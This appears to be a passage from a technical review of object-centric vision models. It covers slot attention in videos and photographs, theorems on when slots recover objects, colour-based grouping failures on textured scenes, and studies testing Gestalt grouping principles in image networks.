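Many video models use a learned network to predict the next frame's slots. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, tested whether this prediction helps. They compared SlotContrast, which trains slots to stay similar between frames, with a version that processed every frame separately. Within single frames, the two were almost equally accurate, with ARIs of 41.9% and 41.7%. When the score also required each object to keep the same slot throughout the video, SlotContrast scored 32.1% and the separate version 12.1%.

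They then removed SlotContrast's prediction network and copied each frame's slots to the next, and the score was no worse, at 33.0%. On these videos, the benefit came from keeping the slots in order, and the learned predictions added nothing measurable. Li and colleagues therefore propose finding slots afresh in each frame and pairing them with the previous frame's slots by similarity. This method performed well on artificial videos and was competitive on real ones, but it could still mismatch the slots for two identical cars that pass each other.

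#### Why slots swap objects

Slots that carry over from one frame to the next can still swap objects, especially when something moves quickly or disappears behind something else. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to using a single vector for two conflicting purposes. The vector has to change with the object's appearance to rebuild the current frame, but it should stay the same to follow the object.

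The other reason is step 5 of the algorithm, which divides each slot's shares by their total. Suppose a dog runs behind a tree, leaving ten visible patches of other things. The dog's slot matches none of them well and has a share of only 0.05 in each, while another slot has 0.95. After step 5, the dog's slot has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 per patch, and the other slot has 0.95 / 9.5 = 0.1. Both slots therefore receive the same update, even though the dog's slot hardly matched anything. The dog's slot begins to fill with features of the tree, and when the dog comes out, another slot may match it better.

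Tran and colleagues correct this by multiplying each weight by the square root of the slot's share. In this example, this shrinks the update to the dog's slot to about 22% of its former size and the other slot's to 97%. They also give each slot two vectors, one for the object's current appearance and one for its lasting features. Together, these changes raised the ARI over objects by 9.7 points on YouTube videos. *TSA* (2026) describes a related method that uses a learned score to stop a slot from updating when its object is absent. The largest gains came on videos where objects were often hidden.

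These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' result. Copying the slots may be enough while an object stays in view, but a hidden object has no patches to match, so the model has to keep the object's slot until the object reappears.

### Slots on photographs in 2026

*Slot-RAE* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) combines slot attention with DINOv3 features and a diffusion decoder. It adds random noise to an image's features and trains the decoder to remove the noise using the slots. The decoder can do this better when the slots describe the scene well. Only the DINOv3 encoder and a separate network for displaying the results as pictures are pretrained. The model still uses a fixed number of slots, seven for COCO and six for Pascal VOC, whose photographs are generally simpler.

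CODA, which Nguyen, Takida and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion as its decoder. In earlier methods of this type, a single slot often mixed features from several objects. One cause is that the decoder's attention to the slots has to add up to 1, even at places that match none of them. CODA adds "register" slots that contain nothing about the image and can absorb the leftover attention. It also replaces half of an image's slots with slots from another image, and trains slot attention so that the decoder does worse with the mixed set. On COCO, CODA's ARI over objects was 47.5%, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 41.4%.

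The next table gives the mean best overlap in percent. The "object" columns treat every object separately, and the "category" columns treat all objects of the same category in a picture, such as all the dogs, as one target. GLASS is a 2025 method that uses Stable Diffusion and automatically generated captions.

| Method | COCO, object | COCO, category | VOC, object | VOC, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
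| Original slot attention | 17.2 | 19.2 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| Slot-RAE | 32.3 | 38.1 | 50.1 | 52.8 |
| QASA | 36.7 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 57.9 |
| CODA | 36.6 | 41.4 | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| GLASS | 40.6 | 48.5 | 58.9 | 62.2 |

Slot-RAE nearly doubles the original method's score on COCO, but even GLASS's masks overlap the true objects by only about 41% on average. The methods use different encoders, so small differences in their scores are little evidence that one method is better than another.

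Researchers also disagree about which of these methods count as unsupervised. Nguyen and colleagues describe CODA as unsupervised because it isn't given masks. Chapin and colleagues call it weakly supervised because its decoder, Stable Diffusion, learned from captioned pictures. Captions often name objects, so a decoder trained on them may already contain knowledge about objects that slot attention didn't discover. Slot-RAE doesn't have this help, so it is better evidence of what slots can learn without language, although its score is lower.

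In every row, the score is higher for categories than for separate objects. This may be partly because the combined targets are larger, and coarse masks match large regions more easily. But we would also expect this pattern if slots sometimes group two dogs together because they look alike.

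## When slots recover objects and when they follow colour

A slot model that puts two dogs in one slot may still rebuild the photograph well, so a low reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee that each slot holds one object. Since 2023, researchers have worked out extra assumptions that do guarantee this. Experiments with textured objects have also shown that many models depended heavily on each object having one plain colour.

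### When the data determine the objects

Suppose every training picture shows two balls at heights a and b. One model could store a in slot 1 and b in slot 2. Another could store the sum a + b in slot 1 and the difference a − b in slot 2, with a decoder that works out the heights before drawing. For heights of 5 and 3, the second model stores 8 and 2. Both models rebuild every picture perfectly, but neither slot in the second model describes a single ball.

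The true factors behind a set of images are identifiable if any model that fits the images must recover them, up to harmless relabelling. With slots, it doesn't matter which slot holds which ball, or whether a slot records height in centimetres or inches, but it does matter if a slot mixes the two balls. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) describes two main ways to rule out such mixing. One is to restrict how the decoder can turn slots into pixels, and the other is to assume something about how the factors are distributed.

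### One cause for each region

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) took the first route in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* and proved the first identifiability theorem for objects. They treat an image as the output of a generator, a function that turns a list of numbers describing each object into pixels. The generator must meet two conditions.

The first, compositionality, is that each pixel depends on at most one object. If a small change to the dog's numbers alters a pixel, a small change to the fence's numbers does not alter that pixel.

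The second, irreducibility, is that no object's pixels divide into two independent parts. Brady and colleagues measure independence with the rank of a set of pixels, which is the number of independent ways those pixels can change when the object's numbers change slightly. Two parts S and T are independent if

rank(S and T together) = rank(S) + rank(T)

and dependent if the left side is smaller. Suppose one number b sets the brightness of two patches, so that patch 1 is b and patch 2 is 0.5b. Each patch can change in one way, and so can the pair, since the patches always brighten together. The rank of the pair is 1, which is less than 1 + 1, so the patches are dependent. If each patch had its own brightness, the pair would have rank 2 and the patches would count as separate objects.

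Together, the conditions define precisely what it means for a region to have one cause. One set of numbers controls the whole region, nothing else affects it, and it can't be split into parts controlled by separate numbers. The parts don't have to look alike. Suppose the body and eraser of Palmer and Rock's pencil each have their own colour but share a position. Each can change in two ways, but together they can change in only three, so they belong to one object. Brady and colleagues point out that a shared position corresponds to common fate, and a shared colour or texture to similarity.

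Two objects can be statistically dependent and still be separate by these definitions. A picture with a coffee cup in it is more likely to contain a table, but the cup and the table are two objects. Likewise, two identical cars are two objects if either could have been different without the other. However, the theorem assumes that every combination of the objects' numbers is possible. If a saddle never leaves its horse, its position can't vary independently of the horse's, and by these definitions the horse and saddle are one object.

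The proof works by counting the numbers each slot needs. Suppose two balls each need three numbers, two for position and one for brightness, and a model has two slots that hold three numbers each. If slot 1 draws the left halves of both balls, it needs six numbers, because each half depends on all three of its ball's numbers. More generally, irreducibility means that the parts of a divided object need more numbers in total than the whole object does. Dividing either ball would therefore push the total above the six numbers available. A slot that draws both balls whole would need six numbers but holds only three, so each slot must draw exactly one ball.

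This argument fails if a pixel can depend on both slots, so the theorem requires the model's own decoder to be compositional too. It also requires perfect reconstruction and slots with no spare capacity. Under these conditions, the theorem proves the idea that slots come to hold objects because objects take less information to describe.

Practical models have spare capacity and imperfect reconstructions, so Brady and colleagues tested how far the theory still applies. They measured departures from compositionality using compositional contrast. For each pixel and pair of slots, this measure multiplies the pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to the other. A pixel with sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.1 adds 0.08, and a pixel that responds to only one slot adds nothing. Among 180 models trained on artificial data, those with low contrast and low reconstruction error recovered the true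 slots. The trend was similar for slot attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder on images of coloured shapes. But the slots of these three models also contained some information about other objects, which the decoders presumably ignored.

### Weaker assumptions

Lachapelle and colleagues relax the condition that each pixel depends on one object. In their additive decoders, each slot produces its own picture and the decoder adds the pictures up:

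image = picture(slot 1) + picture(slot 2) + ...

A pixel can now respond to several slots, but changing one slot can't alter the effect of changing another. Recovering the objects then also requires the pictures to depend on the slots in a sufficiently nonlinear way. If each pixel's brightness were a weighted sum of the balls' heights, a decoder could draw one picture from the sum of the heights and another from their difference, and the two would still add up to the correct image. This doesn't work for actual balls because a pixel brightens and then darkens again as a ball moves past it, so its brightness isn't linear in the ball's height.

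They tested this on images of two balls that moved in two dimensions and never overlapped. An additive and an unrestricted decoder both reconstructed the images with very little error, but the additive decoder scored 92.2% for how well its slots matched the balls, compared with 53.9% for the unrestricted one. In another experiment, the training images never showed both balls in the upper half, yet the additive decoder could generate images with both there. For a whole model to handle such new combinations, the encoder must also encode them correctly. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, proved that this happens if the decoder has a suitable structure and training keeps the encoder consistent with it.

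Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, took the second route and made an assumption about the slots. They fit a mixture of normal distributions to the features of each image, combine the mixtures from all the images, and treat the result as the distribution that slots come from. They prove that the slots are then identifiable up to their order and a linear change of coordinates, even if the decoder is not additive. The method also avoids training on compositional contrast, which they estimate would need at least 125 gigabytes of memory for a batch of 32 images, even with a network of only 500,000 parameters. However, the guarantee now depends on the statistics of a whole collection of objects, which is further from the idea of a single cause behind a region. *LinSlot* (2026) uses a similar mixture assumption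 to identify the separate attributes stored within one slot.

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) unites the two decoder-based results under the principle that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. At the strictest level, different objects never affect the same pixel, as in the 2023 theorem. At the next level, their effects on a pixel add up, as in additive decoders. The new theorem goes one level further and allows a pixel's value to include the product of two numbers from different objects.

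### Reflections, shadows and occlusion

The difference between these levels is easiest to see at one pixel on a cube that reflects a nearby cylinder. Let c be the cube's own brightness at that pixel, r its shininess, and b the cylinder's brightness.

| Situation | Pixel value | One object per pixel | Additive | Products allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | c | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection of fixed strength | c + 0.2b | No | Yes | Yes |
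| Strength depends on the cube's shininess | c + r × b | No | No | Yes |
| Cylinder's edge slides in front of the cube | Changes abruptly from c to b | No | No | No |

Shadows and tinted glass both resemble the third row, since a shadow multiplies the brightness of the lawn it falls on and the glass multiplies the brightness of whatever is behind it. But that row holds only while the reflection stays in place. If the reflection slides across the cube as the cylinder moves, the pixel changes too abruptly for a simple product to describe. An ordinary scene with shadows and overlapping objects, like the dog behind the fence, therefore does not meet the exact conditions of any of the three theorems about decoders.

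Even when every object is opaque, occlusion makes some pixels depend on more than one object. A pixel well inside a fence slat depends only on the fence, but a pixel at the slat's edge depends on both the fence and the dog. Lachapelle and colleagues show that additive decoders can't represent occlusion at all. The decoders used in practice are not quite additive, because the softmax that makes the masks sum to 1 lets one slot's mask reduce another's. Probabilistic slot attention doesn't require an additive decoder, but a single view may still leave it unclear what is hidden. Kori, Toni and Glocker address this in *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities* by combining slots from several views.

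Identical objects cause a more technical problem. If two balls look the same, exchanging their descriptions leaves the image unchanged, so the image has no unique description. The current proofs don't cover this case, though the ambiguity seems harmless because either order gives one ball per slot.

*Interaction Asymmetry* shows that breaking the strictest condition, that only one slot affects each pixel, can improve a model. Brady and colleagues compared slot attention and its usual decoder with a more flexible transformer on CLEVR6, whose shiny solids reflect each other. They penalised the transformer for using several slots at one pixel and for storing unnecessary information. The two models separated objects about equally well, with ARIs of 97.0% and 96.5% when each pixel was assigned to the slot that most affects it. Slot attention kept much closer to one slot per pixel, scoring 95.3%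 on that measure against the transformer's 83.8%, but partly because it failed to draw the reflections, which the transformer reproduced.

### Why the loss can reward colour

The theorems describe models that reconstruct images exactly. A real model always leaves some error, and training it with a pixel loss pushes it towards whichever division of the image reduces that error most easily.

Suppose there are two balls, each with a black left half (brightness 0) and a white right half (brightness 1). A simple model has two slots, and each slot can paint one flat brightness over an area of any shape. If each slot takes one ball, the best brightness it can choose is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every pixel. If one slot takes both black halves and the other takes both white halves, the error is zero. Minimising the loss therefore favours grouping by colour over grouping by object.

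A more capable decoder can reverse this preference. A slot needs four numbers to describe one ball, two for position and two for brightness. It needs five to describe the black halves of both balls, four for their positions and one for brightness. If storage is scarce and the decoder can draw a two-coloured ball, dividing the scene into balls is therefore more efficient. But natural textures can contain hundreds of details, such as pebbles or blades of grass. A model without room to store them may reduce its error most by matching the average colour of large areas.

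Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) recount in *ClevrTex* that IODINE's developers had already noticed that their model tended to segment by colour and failed on natural images. Most test scenes at the time hid the problem because each object had a single colour. Slot attention's high score on greyscale images of solids doesn't rule out the problem, since each solid still had a fairly even shade.

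### Textured objects

ClevrTex keeps the layout of CLEVR scenes, with three to ten objects on a backdrop, but covers everything in realistic materials such as brickwork, rock, fabric and forest floor. Its 50,000 images use 60 materials and four shapes. Karazija and colleagues trained and tested a wide range of models on it, including slot attention, MONet and IODINE. Models that did very well on plain scenes failed to learn good representations of the textured ones.

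However, the materials also dent the surfaces, distort the outlines and sometimes add holes, and the lighting is more varied. Karazija and colleagues therefore made simpler versions that separate some of these factors. One has textured objects on a plain background, so the objects stand out but are not uniform. Another has plain objects on a textured background, so the objects are uniform but the background is busy. These two versions correspond to the two parts of the common-cause assumption. A third always uses the same mossy grass as the background, to test whether models benefit from memorising it.

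Another set of 10,000 images, used only for testing, has 25 new materials and four new shapes. In a camouflage set, every object has the same material as the background, so only light, shadow and perspective reveal the objects.

*Spotlight Attention* (2023) reports that slot attention still could not effectively segment the textured objects in ClevrTex, and that encouraging each slot to attend to one compact area improved the result by almost 10%. This amounts to adding the Gestalt principle of proximity when similarity of colour is not enough.

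Samuele Papa and colleagues (2022) instead used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to give objects complex textures while keeping the true masks known. According to the summary in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, 2022), models with a higher ARI on these objects still had slots that were more useful for predicting the objects' properties, but models with a lower reconstruction error did not. In Dittadi and colleagues' own, simpler datasets, lower reconstruction error went with both more useful slots and a higher ARI. Reconstruction error is therefore a much less reliable guide to whether a model has found objects when the objects have complex textures.

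Yang and Yang (2022) altered the colour and shape of objects separately to find which properties segmentation depended on. If a model improves when each object's colour becomes more uniform but its outline stays the same, variation in colour was part of the difficulty. Simplifying the outlines while keeping the colours tests shape in the same way. This design can separate causes of failure that ClevrTex's full scenes combine. Brady and colleagues cite this study, ClevrTex, and work by Papa and colleagues as evidence that many object-centric methods break down in more realistic settings.

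### Changing scenes after training

A model could also have learned the particular colours in its training images, which would be more superficial than looking for uniform regions. To test this, Dittadi and colleagues trained 250 models, including versions of slot attention, MONet, GENESIS and SPACE, on five sets of artificial scenes. They then tested the models on scenes in which one object had a new colour, a new shape, or a texture in the style of Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*.

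A new colour or shape usually made little difference to the ARI, although slot attention did worse on the Tetris-like blocks. The new texture lowered the ARI moderately in some cases. So the models did not depend on a fixed list of colours, but this is little evidence about whether they relied on uniform colour, because a recoloured object was usually as uniform as before. The modest effect of texture is compatible with the ClevrTex results, because here only one object changed and its surroundings stayed plain, while ClevrTex gave models no plain surfaces to learn from.

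Among changes to the whole scene, covering part of the image with a grey square usually did little harm, but cropping the image and enlarging the rest often lowered the ARI substantially.

*RobustCLEVR* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2023) tested six models on CLEVR-like images with faults such as blur, noise and clouds. The table gives the mean intersection over union, in percent, for four of the models when the strength of each fault varied evenly over its range. Gamma adjustment brightens or darkens the middle tones.

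| Model | Clean | Noise | Clouds | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR | 73.0 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 25.2 |
| IODINE | 66.2 | 67.1 | 39.5 | 22.8 |
| GNM | 61.0 | 58.0 | 35.4 | 45.5 |
| GENESISv2 | 39.0 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 26.0 |

The results for noise and gamma are surprising if these models look only for uniform regions. Noise makes uniform surfaces less uniform, but it had almost no effect, perhaps because it averages out over a large area. Gamma keeps every uniform region uniform, because pixels of equal brightness stay equal, but it lowered the scores of SPAIR and IODINE by about two thirds. It can reduce the contrast between an object and its surroundings, and it also produces brightness levels that are rare in training. These models may therefore depend on familiar brightness levels as well as on uniformity. GNM's scores fell much less, so object-centric models don't all share this weakness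 to the same degree. Training on corrupted images did not reliably remove it. Slot attention was not among the six models, so we can't tell from these results how it would behave.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

DINOSAUR, which Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses slot attention to divide DINO's dense features, a grid of patch vectors, among the slots. The decoder then tries to reconstruct these features instead of the pixels.

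The black-and-white balls show why this can help. Suppose the encoder represents each half of a ball by one number, which depends more on the ball than on the colour. The halves of ball A get 0.9 and 1.1, and the halves of ball B get 1.9 and 2.1. If each slot takes one ball and predicts a single value for it, 1 for A and 2 for B, the squared error is 0.01 per pixel. If one slot takes both black halves (0.9 and 1.9), its best single value is 1.4 and the error is 0.25. The slots and the loss function are the same as before, but grouping by object now gives a lower loss.

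By 2026, masks from feature-based methods overlapped the true objects in COCO photographs roughly twice as much as the original slot attention's masks did, but were still far from accurate.

DINOSAUR solves the problem of colour only as far as the encoder has already solved it. If the encoder gave both halves of both balls the value 1, one slot could hold both balls without any error, just as a slot can hold two dogs. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) found that the features usually contain at least as much information about objects as the slots do. They used 500 COCO photographs with at least five objects each and tested how well each representation could predict whether two patches belonged to the same object. DINOSAUR's slots were right for 68% of pairs on large objects, 77% on medium ones and 75% on small ones. A probe on the dense features scored 71%, 80% and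 79%. FT-DINO, a later slot method, did better than the probe on large objects, at 75%, but not on medium or small ones.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled objects and the slots were not. But such a simple probe could hardly succeed unless the features already contained much of the grouping. The success of slots on photographs is therefore weak evidence about how slot attention itself tends to group things, and the more important question is how the encoder came to give parts of the same object similar features.

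Similar features can also cause a slot to switch objects over time. *iSEE* (2026) describes a video model that can often return an object to its original slot after a long occlusion, but while the object is hidden, the slot sometimes binds to another object that looks like it.

### Telling appearance from cause

On plain scenes like CLEVR's, grouping by appearance and grouping by cause usually produce the same groups, so a high score doesn't show which one a model uses. ClevrTex better exposes models that need plain colours. But each of its objects has a single material, usually different from its neighbours', so a model could pass the main test by grouping patches with similar texture. The camouflage set prevents models from succeeding this way.

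Stronger evidence comes from changing one object and recording which slots change. Lachapelle and colleagues moved one ball along one axis at a time. At most two of the stored numbers changed with the additive decoder, as expected if one block of numbers holds that ball's position, while more than two changed with the unrestricted decoder. Similarly, Dittadi and colleagues found that altering one object in a scene had little effect on how well the slots predicted the properties of the others.

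Even this evidence is ambiguous if every object has its own colour, because a slot that follows red will respond only to the red ball. The two-coloured balls remove the ambiguity. Moving one of them changes one slot if the slots hold objects, but both slots if they hold colours, because each slot then contains half of the ball that moved.

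## Gestalt principles tested in image networks

Most image networks have no slots and output no masks, so researchers can't compare a network's objects with the true ones. They instead use a method from psychology to test whether these networks follow the Gestalt principles. They build displays that differ only in how the parts group, then check whether a network responds to the difference as people do.

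In 1977, James Pomerantz and colleagues showed people four diagonal lines, one in each quarter of a display, and asked which one sloped the opposite way from the other three. People found the odd line much faster when the researchers added the same corner shape to every quarter. The corner alone doesn't show which line is odd, but it forms a closed triangle with a line of one slope and an open figure with a line of the other.

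### What the measures can show

An ordinary image network takes the same time over every picture, so it has no reaction times to compare. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, measured distances between activations instead. They showed a network two images separately and calculated how far apart the activations in each layer were. If D₁ is the distance for two plain lines and D₂ is the distance after adding the corners, then:

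configural effect = (D₂ − D₁) / (D₂ + D₁)

A positive value means that the shared corner made the two images more different inside the network.

This measure needs no extra training, but a difference in activations doesn't show that the network uses that difference. The result also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the corner doubled every activation. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance would double too, giving an effect of (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.33. Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two vectors, would not change. When Biscione and Bowers switched to cosine similarity, their effects shrank and sometimes reversed.

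Other researchers train a small classifier on a network's activations and record its choices. This is closer to an experiment with people, but the extra training may teach the task, and the classifier may succeed by using some cue other than grouping. Some networks learn by filling in hidden parts of images, so researchers can hide part of a display and see what the network puts there. But a network that tends to fill gaps with a plain colour can appear to follow a grouping principle.

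A network that is right as often as people may still work differently, and its mistakes can reveal this. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with published human answers. In one task, the models named objects from filled silhouettes. If a model and a person are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 68% of images (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Error consistency is the fraction of the remaining 32 percentage points that their actual agreement covers, so agreement on 84% of images scores 0.5. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four matched people's mistakes as well as people match each other's.

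Athreya and Malladi present this as a test of closure, but the silhouettes have complete outlines, so it mainly tests recognition by shape. Their other three tasks tested similarity. The models' ranking changed considerably from task to task, so a good score on one Gestalt test is poor evidence of how well a model will do on the others.

### Closure and the last layer

Much of the early work used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Units in deeper layers combine the results and respond to larger areas. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, tested one called Inception, which had learned to classify photographs. They used complete triangles, triangles with the middle of each side missing, and disordered versions in which each remaining corner was turned out of line. Their measure was:

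closure = similarity(aligned corners, complete) − similarity(disordered corners, complete)

The closure score was positive and rose as the visible edges grew longer. Overlapping pixels could not explain the positive score because the complete triangle always had a different orientation from the corners.

Kim and colleagues then varied the training. The network showed no closure after training on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. It showed a weaker effect after training on photographs with random labels, and a weak effect before any training. A small network without local filters showed no closure. Training on meaningful photographs therefore strengthened closure, but the convolutional design also contributed.

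Baker and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2018, using Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs suggest a shape whose edges aren't drawn. They trained the network AlexNet to tell fat rectangles from thin ones, and it succeeded even when only notched discs suggested the rectangles. They then added noise to see which pixels affected its answers. In people, the pixels along the missing edges matter, but they found no sign of this in the network. Kim and colleagues replied that a network could represent the completed shape internally without filling in its edges at particular pixels. The two findings are compatible, because a broken triangle can resemble a whole one in the last layers even if the network never completes the contour.

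Biscione and Bowers tested 16 networks on a wider range of displays. In the first experiment, two images differed only in the position of a dot. Adding one or two dots made the images also differ in proximity, orientation or alignment. At the output layer, all the convolutional networks trained with labels were sensitive to proximity and alignment, and half were sensitive to orientation. The effects ranked in the same order as in people, with proximity strongest. Vision transformers responded consistently only to proximity, and three of the four networks trained without labels showed negative effects.

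The second experiment used 17 sets of line figures from Pomerantz's work. Three of the five sets that help people most produced positive effects in all the networks trained with labels, but only three networks showed positive effects for all five sets. Almost every network showed a positive effect for at least one of the sets that slow people down most. No network's pattern of effects across the 17 sets was significantly correlated with people's.

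In most networks, the positive effects appeared only at the output layer. The added context made almost no difference in early layers and made images harder to tell apart in the middle ones. Vision scientists usually think that people group parts before recognising objects, and that grouping makes recognition easier. But an effect that appears only at the output layer, where a network scores object categories, can't have helped it find the objects. The effect may be a by-product of recognition, for instance if a closed triangle happens to raise the scores of some categories.

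This argument is not conclusive. In people, recognition can influence which region looks like the figure, so the order is not strict. Network layers also don't correspond exactly to stages in the brain. Kim and colleagues found closure in all of the last eleven layers of Inception, although it was weaker in the earlier ones. AlexNet also showed positive effects before its output layer, in layers where every unit receives input from the whole image. Most of the other convolutional networks have only one such layer, the output.

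### Two measures, opposite verdicts

Later studies did not settle whether networks show closure. In *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) trained the last layer of nine networks to name complete polygons, then tested them on polygons with part of each side removed. Accuracy fell sharply when only 10% of each side was missing, and they concluded that the networks lack closure. But the complete polygons were also the training images, so some loss of accuracy on any altered image would be unsurprising.

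In *Finding Closure* (2025), Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues tested nine convolutional networks using both the similarity measure and the configural effect. They enlarged Kim and colleagues' images because some of the disordered corners would otherwise have run off the edge. The table gives their conclusions for four of the networks.

| Network | Broken triangles (similarity) | Kanizsa triangles (similarity) | Broken squares (configural) | Kanizsa squares (configural) |
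|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| Inception V3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ResNet-50 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SqueezeNet | Yes | Weak | No | No |

For both ResNet-50 and SqueezeNet, the two measures of closure give opposite results. We would expect the measures to agree more often if closure were a general ability of a network. However, one tests whether a broken shape resembles a complete one, while the other tests whether adding parts makes two broken shapes easier to tell apart.

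Some of the positive results are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues name DenseNet-121 as one of only two networks that showed closure throughout, but on the broken triangles its score rose by 0.0006 for each extra pixel of visible edge. Over the full range of 26 pixels, the total rise is less than 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Similarity and self-attention

Self-attention, the step in which a vision transformer mixes its patch vectors, could group patches directly. Paria Mehrani and John Tsotsos argued in 2023 that this step has little in common with human attention and is closer to grouping by similarity. In their experiments, self-attention grouped shapes that shared features such as colour, but often failed to favour the odd item that stands out to people.

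A small example shows why mixing patch vectors can group patches. Suppose two reddish patches have vectors (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), and a green patch has (0, 2). If we leave out the learned matrices, the score between two patches is the dot product of their vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The first red patch gives 72% of its weight to itself, 27% to the other red patch and 1% to the green one. When each patch takes the weighted average of all three vectors, the red ones move to (1.84, 0.16) and (1.67, 0.33), much closer together than before, while the green one moves only to (0.10, 1.90).

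In a real transformer, the learned matrices determine what counts as a good match, so two patches can score highly without looking alike. A patch could give most of its weight to the neighbour that continues its edge, and *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) found parts of transformers that track such continuity. Self-attention makes grouping easy to carry out, but which patches it groups depends on training.

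### Linking contour fragments

*A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) studied good continuation with displays of 256 small striped patches at various angles. In half of the displays, 12 of the patches lined up along a hidden path. The matching displays had patches in the same places, but those 12 had random angles, so a network could not succeed using the patches' positions alone.

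Doshi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer of AlexNet to detect the path, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy never exceeded 60% with an untrained network. It reached 68% after ordinary training on photographs, and 94% after further training of the whole network on paths. This last version depended on alignment, since its accuracy fell almost to chance when they shifted the 12 patches up to 8 pixels off the path but left them close together and at similar angles.

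AlexNet links contours without connections within a layer or feedback from later layers, though many vision scientists had thought one or the other was necessary. To find out how, Doshi and colleagues built versions whose units respond to much smaller areas. A fifth-layer unit covers a square 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, but only 11 to 33 pixels wide in these versions. The restricted versions still recognised objects fairly well, but after training on paths, their fifth layers supported only 52% to 71% accuracy, compared with 89% for AlexNet. A version of AlexNet with half the usual training on photographs also reached 89%, so AlexNet's better object recognition doesn't explain the gap. The network seems to link fragments by combining nearby ones over gradually larger areas.

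The network resembled people only after a particular kind of training. Doshi and colleagues asked 78 people which of two displays contained a path, then compared their accuracy on each pair with the strength of the network's response. A version trained on a wide range of curves detected sharp bends better than people did, and the correlation between its responses and their accuracy was only 0.19. For a version trained on paths that turned by 20 degrees from one patch to the next, the correlation was 0.77, almost as high as the consistency of the human data allowed. They found this angle by comparing 16 versions with people, so the close match is partly a result of selection. However, none of the versions learned from human answers.

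AlexNet reached only 68% when trained on photographs alone, so a network apparently has little need to link long contours in order to classify photographs. The restricted versions support this, since they recognised objects without being able to process most of a contour at once.

### The training objective

Other training tasks might encourage grouping more than classification does. A masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found activation patterns in such a model that fit several Gestalt principles. A Kanizsa triangle stood out from its surroundings only when the notches lined up. Blank gaps in a dotted curve had activations similar to those of the dots. Convex regions had activations like those of objects in photographs, and concave regions had activations like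 those of backgrounds. These are mostly single examples, some from selected parts of the network, so they don't show how reliable the effects are.

Li and colleagues built an odd-one-out test. Each trial has one photograph and two computer-made versions that keep its local textures but scramble its layout. Most networks trained to classify did worse than the 32 people who took the test. Masked autoencoders and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, did much better than those networks and sometimes better than people. Further training on classification lowered the scores, but keeping only the strongest activations helped restore them.

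This supports the idea that classification gives networks little reason to represent the layout of a whole image. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't measure any Gestalt principle directly. The correct answer is always the only real photograph, so a network could succeed by noticing small flaws that the two artificial images share. In Biscione and Bowers' tests, networks trained without labels mostly did worse than classifiers. Those tests used different models and a different measure, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they don't support the general claim that training without labels produces Gestalt grouping.

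### Figure and ground

When two regions meet at an edge, people usually see one as an object (the figure) and the other as background (the ground) continuing behind it. They tend to see a region as the figure if it is convex or surrounded by the other. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether 25 transformers use such cues. The researchers trained linear probes to label patches as figure or ground in photographs with one main object. They then applied the probes, without further training, to the same photographs with the textures or colours replaced by random ones, and then to artificial displays that each isolated one cue.

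The table gives the percentage of patches that the probes labelled correctly. The simple rules choose by position, or by the area or location of the true regions.

| Display | Range over 25 models | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.8–98.2 | 92.4 |
| Random textures | 85.8–98.6 | 94.4 |
| Surrounded shapes | 78.7–98.6 | 72.1 |
| Convex regions | 55.5–73.0 | 55.0 |
| Parallel edges | 49.8–65.2 | 62.7 |
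| Symmetric regions | 50.1–56.7 | 52.3 |

The results for random textures show that most of the models don't need familiar textures. These results are weaker evidence about shape than they look, because a rule based only on area scores 94.4%, higher than nine of the 25 models. The surrounded shapes are a better test because their outlines are random, so the models can't recognise them, and some cover more than half the picture, so area is a poor guide. Every model beat the simple rules on this test, and the best was almost perfect.

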